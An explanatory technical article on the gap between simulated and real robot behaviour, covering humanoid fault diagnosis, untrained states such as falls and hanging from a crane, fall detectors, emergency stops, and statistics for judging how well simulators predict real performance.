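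Engineers can test the robot's software without moving the robot by feeding its recorded sensor readings to a copy of the policy on a computer. If the copy's outputs differ from the commands in the robot's log, the software on the robot is at fault, for example because it passes the joint values in the wrong order.

A suspected cause should reproduce the fault when added to the simulator, as noise did for the cart. If it does, that cause is enough to produce the fault, though a different one could still be responsible on the real machine. Video alone is rarely enough to run any of these tests.

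| Visible symptom | Possible causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fast shaking that continues at rest | Over-sensitive policy with noise or delay; unstable joint controller | Send smooth targets without the policy. If the shaking stops, add noise and delay to the simulator one at a time |
| A limb swings past its target, then settles | More inertia than simulated; too little damping; delay | Send one joint the same sudden change of target in both. A late start points to delay, a larger swing after a prompt start to inertia or damping |
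| Slow, regular sway | Habit learned in training; delayed balance corrections | Run the policy in simulation. If it sways there too, training is the likely cause. If not, add the measured delay |
| Steady lean, turn or sideways drift | Sensor offset; unequal legs; sloping floor | Turn the robot round and repeat. Drift towards the same side of the room points to the floor. Otherwise, check the sensor readings with the robot level and still |
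| A joint stops short or moves in small jumps | Friction; play in the gears; low stiffness | Move the joint slowly both ways without the policy. A gap that appears at each reversal points to friction or play |
| Falls only in fast or strenuous movements | Torque limit; low battery; slipping foot | Compare requested torque with motor current, then repeat with a full battery. Check the video for a foot that slides first |
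| The same odd gait in simulation and on the robot | Reward; reference motion | Change the suspected reward term or reference motion and train again |

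## What does a policy do in a situation it was never trained for?

A policy keeps sending commands even when the robot has fallen over or hangs from a crane with its feet in the air. Roboticists call situations unlike those in training *out-of-distribution states*. The T1's policy is a fixed series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, so it turns any 47 input numbers into twelve joint targets. It has no output for signalling that a situation is unfamiliar, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to keep still when its sensor readings are strange.

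The commands can also be very large. Suppose the trunk never rotated faster than 2 radians per second in training, and the policy learned to shift a hip target by 0.2 radian for each radian per second. If the trunk rotates at 5 radians per second and the network continues the same trend, the target shifts by 1 radian. With a stiffness of 60, the joint controller responds with 60 newton-metres of torque. In another network, the shift might level off or reverse direction. Training never corrected the output in that range, so the output there is a by-product of what the network learned from other inputs.

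Neither the random spread of the commands during exploration nor the critic's estimate of future reward measures the policy's uncertainty. In many implementations, the spread is a single value per joint, the same in every state, and engineers switch it off on the robot. The critic is used only in the simulator, and it wasn't trained on the unfamiliar state either.

### Training stops at the fall

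The largest gap in a walking robot's training is usually what happens after a fall. *Embrace Collisions* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) explains that earlier humanoid projects ended a training episode when the trunk tilted too far or dropped too low, and mostly assumed that only the feet touch the ground. Ending the episode avoids spending simulation time on a robot that is lying down, but it also means the policy is never trained for when the robot is on its back.

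The physical robot has no such reset. Unless a person or a safety program steps in, the policy keeps reading the sensors and sending commands to the legs. The stepping cycle in the T1's inputs keeps advancing whatever the robot is doing, so a policy of this kind may keep making stepping movements while the robot lies on the floor.

Adding fallen robots to the simulation isn't enough by itself to teach a policy to get up. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, trained a policy for the G1 humanoid to copy martial-arts movements and to get up after a fall. When they started episodes from random fallen postures and kept the usual rules for ending them, every episode ended after one step. When they allowed a bad posture for three seconds (150 steps), episodes lasted about that long, but the robot never stood up. It learned to stand up when they kept the three-second allowance and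 mixed fallen starts with ordinary ones. Training then took about 16,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for copying the movements alone.

### The robot called DeREK

A well-known video may show a policy running in a state it was never trained for. In July 2025, Cix Liv of the robot combat company REK posted a clip of a humanoid he called DeREK, which hangs from a crane and flails its arms and legs until the crane falls over. In a follow-up post quoted in Futurism's *I'm so sorry*, Liv blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

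When Ngo (2025) wrote *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, nobody had independently verified the clip, and Futurism could not tell whether it was a publicity stunt. Liv had asked viewers to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Neither article cites a log of the robot's commands or an outside engineer, so Liv is the only source for the explanation. The reports also disagree about the robot. Ngo identifies it as a Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid, and mentions a May 2025 clip of another H1 thrashing on a crane. Futurism thought DeREK was the smaller G1, while Fox News called it "DeREX" and said it was in a factory in China.

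Liv's explanation fits the normal way to start such a robot. According to the *Unitree H1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, the robot's German distributor, the operator hangs the H1 from a frame, switches it on, and moves it into a preparatory posture. The operator then lowers it until its feet touch the ground and the body is steady, and only then starts the walking program and, last, removes the rope. In example software from Fourier, another humanoid manufacturer, the operator similarly confirms that the robot is standing firmly before the policy takes over.

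The manual also describes a different fault. The H1's built-in motion program starts automatically and keeps sending commands. If engineers start their own software without first disabling that program, the two sets of commands conflict and the robot may jitter. Engineers disable the program while the robot hangs, so this mistake could happen in the same setting, and the clip alone can't rule it out.

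### How a hanging robot could start to thrash

If Liv is right, the thrashing could have developed through the steps below. They are inferred from how balancing policies work, not from DeREK's data, and the numbers are invented.

When the robot is in the air, its ankles lose their effect first. On the floor, the 30-kilogram robot from the earlier torque example needs about 7.5 newton-metres from each ankle to hold a lean of 5 degrees. With a stiffness of 60, the policy produces this torque by setting each ankle's target angle 0.125 radian (about 7 degrees) beyond the actual angle. In the air, nothing resists the foot, so it turns through those 7 degrees and the torque disappears. The trunk still leans, so the policy still receives a reading that requires a correction.

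The policy might next try to take a step. A robot that leans forward on the ground can catch itself by swinging a leg forward and planting the foot. Without a floor, the swing turns the trunk the opposite way about the hips, tipping it further forward. If the legs have an inertia of 2 kg·m², the rest of the body has 3, and both turn freely about the hips, swinging the legs forward by 10 degrees relative to the trunk tips the trunk forward by 4 degrees. *Olympus* (2025) uses this effect deliberately, with a policy that turns the body of a four-legged jumping robot by moving its legs. In one test, the robot hung from a rope.

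Each correction can therefore increase the error that caused it. Let $\theta_0$ be the original lean, $g$ the number of degrees the policy swings the legs for each degree of lean, and $r$ the share of that swing that reaches the trunk, here 0.4. The total lean is then

$$\theta = \theta_0 + r\,g\,\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_0}{1-r\,g} \quad\text{if } r\,g<1$$

With $g = 1.5$, an original lean of 5 degrees settles at 12.5 degrees. With $g = 3$, the product $rg$ is 1.2, so each correction is 20 percent larger than the one before, and the lean grows until the joints reach their limits.

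A robot hanging from its shoulders also behaves like a pendulum. Gravity pulls it back towards upright, so it swings instead of tipping steadily, and well-timed leg movements can build up the swing, as they do for a child on a playground swing. Ngo gives the H1's weight as 47 kilograms. A robot of that weight swinging out to 30 degrees pulls sideways on the crane with about 200 newtons at the end of each swing. Violent limb movements would add to that, so the crane could have collapsed without unusual motor power.

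The policy's inputs may contain a clue that the feet are in the air. The T1's policy can work out the gap between a joint's target and its actual angle from its inputs, and this gap almost vanishes when the joint carries no load. But if every training episode starts on the ground and ends soon after a fall, training does not reward the policy for recognising that the robot is hanging.

### Balancing policies tested on a rope

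In *HAFO*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested balancing policies on a suspended G1. They wanted a robot that could work at height, for example cleaning windows while hanging from ropes. To train the policies, they attached a virtual spring and damper to the simulated robot, pulled on it with gradually increasing force, and varied where and when the force acted. One policy controlled the legs and another the arms.

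They compared this method with four alternatives in simulation, all hanging from a rope:

| Policy | Roughness of commands (lower is smoother) | Arm tracking error (radians) |
|---|---|---|
| HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 |
| HAFO without the force training | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 |
| HAFO without the learned arm policy | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Learned legs, arms replay a motion | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 |
| Learned legs, trained with a fixed upper body | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 |

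The second row is the most useful comparison because it shows the same method without the force training. The commands become about twelve times rougher, which supports the idea that a policy needs training with ropes to stay steady on one. The large spreads in the last two rows suggest that the same policy could hang fairly still in one test and thrash in another.

On the physical G1, only HAFO completed the full sequence of lifting the robot, working in the air and landing. It could also start while the robot was hanging, the situation that Liv warned against. Under the baseline, the robot oscillated violently. Dong and colleagues' interpretation is that the baseline treated the normal swinging of the rope as a loss of balance and responded with emergency movements. This is close to the mechanism above, but they give no step-by-step record of the commands. The result makes Liv's account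 more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because DeREK ran an unidentified policy and may have been a different model of robot.

Hanging isn't an especially difficult state once training includes it. *SwingBot* (2026) trained a humanoid to move hand over hand along overhead bars. The physical robot completed sequences with alternating hands and lifted its legs to regain its balance when somebody pulled on it.

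### Training for falls and unusual postures

Zhuang and Zhao exposed their policy to a wider range of situations in training by changing the rule for ending an episode. The policy receives a series of target postures, and an episode ends only if the robot is more than half a metre or about one radian away from a target when that target is due. The robot can therefore lie down when a target requires it. They also allowed every part of the body to touch the ground, and collected motions with extreme trunk angles because most motions in AMASS, the usual dataset of human motion, are upright. The policy then followed such motions on a real G1 robot without further training.

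Lei and colleagues created many kinds of fall by switching off the simulated motors and letting the robot drop with random friction. They also rewarded recovery whenever the shoulders were far from their intended height. The physical G1 got up from its front, back and side and from twisted postures, then resumed its movement. Recovery took 0.69 seconds on average, compared with 2.06 for the stand-up policy HoST.

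The average in that comparison includes only trials in which the robot stood up, and it combines results from simulation and hardware. HoST did much worse in another team's test. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that, under HoST, the robot's legs often crossed on a mat and it barely stood before collapsing. The team's own policy, FIRM, recovered on the same mat and on slippery plastic sheets while carrying 2.7 kilograms. Each team chose the conditions under which it tested its rival's policy, so neither result settles how reliable HoST is.

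*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports a clearer count. A Unitree H1-2, an upgraded H1, stood up in all ten hardware trials from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions. Ten successes could still come from a fairly unreliable policy, because one that works 74 percent of the time would succeed in every trial in about one out of twenty sets of ten.

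A robot that can't avoid a fall can at least land better. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a researcher pushed a G1 while it was stepping in place, and the team switched it to a separate falling policy at the same moment. The robot braced itself with its limbs in a triangle that protected its most important parts. The researchers knew when the push would come, but a robot that falls unexpectedly needs a program to trigger the switch.

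### Detecting an unfamiliar state

A detector can run beside the policy and raise an alarm. One simple method records the sensor readings $x$ during normal operation, computes their average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary together, and measures how unusual a new reading is:

$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

This quantity $d$, the Mahalanobis distance, can flag an unusual combination of readings even when each reading is normal by itself. Suppose two joint angles each have a standard deviation of one degree and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then $d$ is about 2 when both angles are two degrees above average, but about 9 when one is two degrees above and the other is two degrees below.

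Engineers determine the rate of false alarms when they choose the alarm threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which tests robots that handle objects, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from familiar runs, so about 5 percent of further familiar runs should cause an alarm. This estimate is rough for the real robot, which supplied only ten runs. Even if the threshold equalled the highest of ten scores, the next familiar run would have a one in eleven (9 percent) chance of exceeding it.

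A robot can succeed in an unusual state and fail in a familiar one. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested how well five general detectors predict failures of a policy for handling objects. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it doesn't flag, for which guessing gives 0.5. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks they had already seen and between 0.55 and 0.70 on new tasks. At 0.64, a detector that raises false alarms in 20 percent of successful runs would miss 52 percent of failures. On real robots, the Mahalanobis method scored somewhat higher, between 0.63 and 0.78.

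These figures come from arms that pick up and move objects, so they don't directly give error rates for walking robots. A balancing robot also has less time to respond. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a network to recognise the start of a humanoid's fall, using data that excluded the uncertain moments between stable and falling. The network misclassified fewer than 0.1 percent of stable states as falls and gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds before impact. A version that kept those moments and labelled falls from much earlier gave 1.22 seconds of warning but misclassified 4.1 percent of stable states.

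Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms when the detector checks many times per second. At 50 checks per second and 0.06 percent per check, a false alarm would occur every 33 seconds on average if the errors were independent. At 4.1 percent, about two would occur every second. Real errors tend to cluster, so a robot would have fewer separate alarms, but each one could make it throw itself to the ground for no reason. These two measures also leave out falls that the network misses completely.

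Fall prediction is hard to evaluate on a physical robot. *Standing Tall* (2025) tested a detector on a two-legged robot, where it classified 4 of 8 abrupt faults and 3 of 6 gradual ones as likely to cause a fall. The other seven are misses only if the robot fell. The false-alarm rate is unknown because each alarm started a recovery controller, so the test couldn't show whether the robot would have stayed up without it.

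A policy can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty if designers add an output for it. *PROOF* (2026) does this for a legged robot with a depth camera. The network predicts a summary of the terrain and how far off that prediction may be. A common loss for this purpose is

$$L = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

where $e$ is the actual error and $\sigma$ the predicted uncertainty. When the error is 2, raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 2 lowers the loss from 2 to 1.19. When the error is 0.1, the same change raises it from 0.005 to 0.69. The network therefore does best to predict high uncertainty only where it expects large errors. If the uncertainty is too high, *PROOF* removes the camera information and the robot walks by proprioception alone, which it has also practised. The method only covers bad camera images. It offers no alternative if the robot's body is in an unfamiliar state, and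 the uncertainty estimate is itself a network output that can be wrong far from the training data.

DeREK's reported situation would have been much easier to detect than most. The legs of a standing 47-kilogram robot carry about 460 newtons, while those of a hanging robot carry nothing. A program could check for this load before starting the policy, without having to recognise unfamiliar states in general.

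### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when it loses power and its brakes engage, but a standing humanoid falls. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes between cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping under control with the power left on. A humanoid may need power to get into a posture where it can safely be switched off. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

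| Action | What the motors do | Standing robot | Hanging robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power | Produce no torque | Collapses | Limbs drop and swing freely |
| Damping mode | Resist motion but hold no position | Sinks, and may tip over | Limbs sink slowly |
| Controlled crouch | Move to a low posture while keeping balance | Lowers itself if the controller still works | No use without a floor |

If the legs offered no resistance, a robot's trunk would drop half a metre in 0.32 seconds and hit the ground at about 3 metres per second. Friction and spinning motor parts slow a real collapse. In the FIRM tests, the team set all motor torques to zero for half a second to imitate a power cut, and the robot regained its balance when the torque returned. A robot can't recover this way from a longer cut, and MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1 falls if either of its two batteries runs out.

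Damping mode is the H1's emergency stop. The operator presses two buttons on the remote control, and according to the manual the robot slowly lowers itself to the ground. Its speed depends on the damping gain. If gravity loads a bent knee with 30 newton-metres, the knee's speed in radians per second approaches 30 divided by the gain. With a gain of 3, as in one of the T1's walking settings, that is 10 radians per second, and at that speed the knee folds through 90 degrees in 0.16 seconds. With a gain of 30, it takes 1.6 seconds. Damping needs no information about balance, so it still works when the policy is at fault, but it doesn't prevent the robot from toppling onto a person beside it.

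A controlled crouch avoids the drop, but it needs working sensors, motors and software, any of which may be at fault. The H1 has a related function that seats it over five seconds. This requires a chair behind the robot and a person to support its back, so the function is suitable for ending a session, not as an emergency stop.

A hanging robot is easier to stop because the rope carries its weight. If Liv's team had cut the power or switched to damping while the crane was upright, the limbs would have stopped driving the swing. According to Supercar Blondie's *'Fighter' humanoid robot sparks safety concerns after it lashes out in mid-air*, Liv told another user that the robot had only a "networked" kill switch. Such a switch fails if either the connection or the software that receives the signal fails.

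## How is the gap measured?

Tests like those above can trace one fault on one robot, but deciding how far to trust a simulator takes measurements over many motions and trials. Engineers measure the reality gap by comparing simulated motion and sensor readings with real ones. They measure the performance gap by running the same policy in simulation and on the real robot and comparing the results. They need both measurements because a more accurate simulator can still produce a worse policy, as it did in Singh's audit.

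### Replaying a recording

One recording is enough for a first measurement of the difference in dynamics. Engineers log the commands that a real robot received, send the same commands to the simulated robot from the same starting state, and compare the two motions. The *replay error* is

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2$$

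where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend it for early prototypes and for cases where new tests on the robot would be too expensive or dangerous. The units affect the result, because the state combines angles with speeds. An error of 1 radian per second in a joint's speed counts 100 times as much as an error of 0.1 radian in its angle, so engineers have to scale the quantities or report them separately.

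Replay is misleading for a robot that has to balance, because the simulated robot receives the recorded commands regardless of how it moves. An arm bolted to a table tolerates small errors because its joint controllers keep pulling each joint towards its target. Nothing similar corrects a standing robot's lean during replay, and if its centre of mass is 0.6 metres above the ground, the lean grows by about 50 percent every tenth of a second. Even in a perfect simulator, a starting lean that is off by 0.1 degrees puts the simulated robot 5.7 degrees away from the recording after one second and more than 40 degrees away after 1.5 seconds. If the state includes only the lean, the replay error is 0.015 square degrees over the first tenth of a second and 4.0 over the first second.

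Aljalbout and colleagues call a high replay error a strong indicator of a large reality gap. For a balancing robot, though, a high error may mean only that the engineers measured the starting lean imprecisely. Engineers can restart the simulation from the recorded state every tenth of a second, so that errors have little time to grow, but these short windows can miss slow effects, such as a motor that weakens as it heats up.

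Another remedy is to let the policy correct itself both in simulation and on the robot, then compare the resulting forces. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) does this with a four-legged robot that rocks its body back and forth. It averages the real force on the right hind foot over about 40 cycles and compares it with the simulated force at each point in the cycle. The comparison stays stable, but the policy's corrections can hide part of the physical difference, as they did for the cart with a speed sensor.

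A low replay error can also be misleading. On the Franka arm, the settings that matched the recordings best gave the worst transfer. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) proposes learning an estimate of the gap instead. Its networks translate simulated and real states into a shared description, and the method measures the gap by the mismatch between the two translations. Lin and Sun tested this in the MuJoCo simulator, so its value on hardware is still unknown.

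### Comparing images and other sensor readings

For cameras, a common measure of similarity is the peak signal-to-noise ratio. If each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255 and MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels, then

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. Suppose one simulated image is 10 levels too bright everywhere. Another has the right brightness but shows a cup in the wrong place, so that 1 percent of its pixels are off by 100 levels. Both have an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28 decibels, although only the misplaced cup would send a gripper to the wrong spot.

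The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure instead of individual pixels. The Fréchet and kernel inception distances compare whole collections of images, using features extracted by a pretrained image network. They don't need matching pairs, so they are convenient for checking whether simulated images look realistic in general. But a simulator could do well on these distances even if every object in its images were slightly out of place.

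A more direct test is to show simulated images to a policy while it controls a real arm. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang et al., 2025) did this with simulated copies of real scenes, built from short video scans. The results suggested that the images caused more of the remaining error than the physics did. Some of the faults in the images were ones a person would hardly notice, such as slightly different lighting or a missing shadow between two objects.

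For other sensors, engineers can keep the robot still and compare the average reading, the spread, and how long each error persists. They need the last comparison because a sensor that flickers at every reading can have the same average and spread as one that drifts for minutes.

### Success, reward, tracking error and falls

The most common measure of the performance gap is the success rate, the share of trials that succeed, but it depends on a reliable test for success. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, counted a run by a wheeled robot as a success if it stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. Position estimates from the robot's own wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 centimetres on average, too inaccurate for this test. The team added a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 centimetres.

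The total reward is more detailed, since it also reflects how quickly or smoothly the robot moved. To compute it on hardware, engineers need quantities that the robot may not measure, such as its true speed, so they often have to film the robot with a motion-capture system. They also have to use the same reward function in simulation and on hardware. Tracking error, the difference between the commanded and the actual speed, is easier to interpret. A robot that is commanded to walk at 0.5 metres per second and walks at 0.4 has an error of 0.1 metres per second, regardless of the other terms in the reward.

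Walking robots need several measures at once. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboGauge, a test suite for the four-legged Unitree Go2. It scores speed and turning errors, motor power, joints that pass their safe limits, sideways tilt, how abruptly the torque changes, and how close the robot comes to tipping or slipping. The tests cover seven kinds of terrain, and a binary search finds the hardest level the robot can cross. Wu and colleagues trained their policies in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and ran the suite in another, MuJoCo. This exposes a policy that exploits an error in Isaac Gym, unless MuJoCo has the same error.

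Measuring how often a robot falls requires both the number of falls and the total running time. Ten 30-second runs without a fall add up to only five minutes. If a fall is equally likely at any moment, that result is still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate of 36 falls an hour.

### What twenty trials can show

Real trials are slow, so many teams run only 10 or 20 per policy. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true success rates:

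$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of trials, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95 percent interval. About 95 of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 70 to 97 percent.

A second policy with 14 successes in 20 has an interval from 48 to 85 percent. The difference from the first policy's 18 successes could be due to chance, since two equally good policies with 32 successes between them would differ by at least this much about 24 percent of the time. Engineers need about 62 trials of each policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 90 and 70 percent.

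Large gaps are easier to establish. If the drawer policy that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded in 8 of 52 real trials, the confidence interval for its real-world success rate is about 8 to 28 percent, far below its 84 percent in simulation.

The interval accounts only for chance variation between repeated trials under the same conditions. It doesn't cover another building, another copy of the robot or a policy from a new training run. Researchers can easily run enough simulated trials to make their interval very narrow, but the real trials still limit how precise the comparison is.

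### Does a better score in simulation mean a better robot?

Engineers often use a simulator to choose between policies. For this they don't need the exact success rates, provided that the policies that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. Kadian and colleagues proposed the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* to measure this. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the robot, then

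$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all policies. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, usually written $r$. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores say little about real ones.

Researchers tested nine policies that drove a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, to given points in a room with cardboard obstacles. All nine learned in the Habitat simulator, but with different cameras and training settings. The team scanned the room in three arrangements to build a simulated copy of each. Each policy drove five routes three times in each arrangement, giving 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about 40 hours.

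The researchers measured both success and path efficiency. Path efficiency is zero for a failed run. For a successful run, it compares the shortest possible path with the one the robot took. The original simulator settings came from a 2019 navigation competition.

| Simulator setting | Correlation for success | Correlation for path efficiency | Pairs of policies in the wrong order, by efficiency |
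|---|---|---|---|
| As in the competition | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 of 36 |
| Without sliding along walls | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 of 36 |

In the competition setting, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success on the robot varied widely. Part of the reason was that the policies exploited the simulator. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and the efficiency score counted the slide as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through the wall. The policies learned to take these shortcuts, which they can't use on the real robot because it stops when its bumper touches something.

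Kadian and colleagues searched 22 combinations of sliding and random motion error for the one with the highest correlation. The best combination had no sliding and no motion error. The absence of motion error is odd, since the real robot does move imprecisely, and they suspect their error model was unrealistic.

The improvement is large, but its size is uncertain. With nine policies, a standard 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.844 runs from 0.41 to 0.97. The team also chose the best setting using the same nine policies and room as in the reported result, which favours that setting. A test with new policies in another room would be stronger evidence. The explanation for the shortcuts doesn't depend on these statistics, because it rests on the simulated paths, which crossed walls.

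### What a high correlation can hide

Simulated and real success rates can be perfectly correlated even when the gap between them is large. Suppose five policies succeed in 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of simulated trials, and in 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, although every policy's success rate is 40 percentage points lower on the robot. The simulated results would be enough to pick the best policy, but not to predict that it fails in half of real trials.

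*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, therefore adds the mean bias error:

$$\text{MBE} = \bar x - \bar y$$

The bias is the average success rate in simulation minus the average on the robot. In the example it is 40 points. But errors in opposite directions cancel. If the real rates were 72, 71, 70, 69 and 68 percent, the correlation would still be 1 and the bias would be 0, even though the simulated rate would be 18 points too high for the best policy and 18 points too low for the worst. Errors do not cancel in the average *absolute* difference, which would be 10.8 points here.

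Correlation doesn't directly measure ranking errors either, so *SimFoundry* (2026) and many other recent studies also report the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. It then averages these values across policies, and the best score is zero. For example, if three policies have real success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, a simulator that swaps only the last two scores 0.03, while one that reverses the whole order scores 0.23.

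Pooling several tasks can also give a high correlation even when the simulated results rank the policies wrongly. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90 percent of simulated trials on an easy task and 20 percent on a hard one, while policy B succeeds in 80 and 10 percent. On the robot, A succeeds in 80 and 10 percent, and B in 90 and 20 percent. The simulated ranking is wrong on both tasks, yet the correlation over the four pairs of scores is 0.96, because success rates are much higher on the easy task both in simulation and on the robot. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task in this way, but also calculates rank violations separately for each task, which would reveal the error. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) calculates Kadian's coefficient across objects instead of policies. A high value there means that the same objects are difficult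 in simulation and on the robot, not that the simulator ranks policies correctly.

### How well do current simulators predict real results?

Most of the recent comparisons use vision-language-action models, which are policies for robot arms that receive camera images and a written instruction. Some test them in a physics engine, as Jain and colleagues do. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing physics simulators. Other comparisons use a *world model*, a network that predicts the next camera images from the robot's commands. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapts Google's video generator Veo for this purpose. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares another world model with RoboArena, a large benchmark on real arms.

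| Study | Policies | Real trials | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | Over 1,600 | Accurate ranking, but predicted success too low |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | 480 | Average $r$ of 0.9 over six scenes, lowest 0.81 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | Taken from RoboArena | $r$ of 0.989 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 | 1,115 | Average $r$ of 0.40 (SIMPLER), 0.73 (VLA-Arena) and 0.79 (REALM) |

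High correlations are less certain when they come from only a few policies. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, four policies would still produce a correlation of 0.81 or more about one time in ten. Jain and colleagues found correlations at least that high in all six scenes, which is better evidence than a single scene, but they tested the same four policies in each. Their scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena's. *RoboWorld* compared eight policies and has a narrower interval, from about 0.94 to 0.998, but it used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether its simulated runs succeeded.

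Jain and colleagues got these results only after training each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, to adapt it to simulated images. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, but too much of the training also weakened the correlation. The policy tested in simulation is therefore a slightly altered copy of the one that runs on the robot.

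LIBERO, an established benchmark of simulated household tasks, was a much worse guide to real performance. Nearly all the policies that Jain and colleagues tested succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of LIBERO trials, while their results on real robots ranged from poor to good. Ctrl-World, an open-source world model, often showed objects changing in impossible ways when the gripper touched them, and its rank violation was 0.22.

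In the side-by-side comparison of three simulators, how accurately a simulator ranked the policies depended on what the researchers varied. When they changed lighting and blur, VLA-Arena ranked the best policy on the real arm fourth and the worst second. When they reworded the instructions, it ranked all five policies correctly. REALM was more consistent, and further training in it raised its average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878. These figures rest on five real trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change. Four successes in five would have an interval from 38 to 96 percent, so some of the ranking errors may come from the real trials rather than the simulator. Pooling nine tasks narrows the interval, but with 45 trials, a success rate near 50 percent is still uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

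Choromanski and colleagues ran the most real trials among the studies that report a number. They tested versions of one policy on a two-armed robot in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. For the best version, they also measured how new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects affected success, and their world model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results. The model sometimes made an object appear from nowhere, and it had difficulty with contact and small objects. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, which is too short for many household jobs.

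Some claims rest on only a few policies and tasks. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success, but for four policies on three tasks. Its points lie close to the line where the two are equal, which is also evidence against a large constant loss. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checks its simulator against reality with three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality, and one failed in both. Coin tosses would predict all three real outcomes correctly one time in eight.

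None of the high correlations applies directly to walking robots. Developers train vision-language-action models largely on recordings of real arms, so these policies have had little or no chance to exploit the simulator that tests them. A walking policy usually learns in its simulator from the start, as Kadian's wall-sliding policies did, so it has had that chance. Wu and colleagues say the available evaluation suites for walking are limited, and that high training reward often fails to guarantee a stable robot.

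### What the averages miss

A robot that moves violently once in 1,000 trials has only a 2 percent chance of doing so in a test of 20. Twenty trials without such an event are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. Engineers need about 3,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand event.

Even when the event occurs, an average can hide it. Suppose a joint's speed typically varies by 1 radian per second, and for a tenth of a second in a one-minute test it reaches 15. The root-mean-square speed rises from 1 to only 1.17. Averaging 40 cycles, as in the comparison of foot forces, would reduce a single spike of 400 newtons to 10. Engineers can catch such events by recording the highest speed, torque and contact force in each run, and how often a motor reaches its limit. They have to log fast enough, since a log with 50 entries per second has only a one in four chance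 of recording a 5-millisecond spike.

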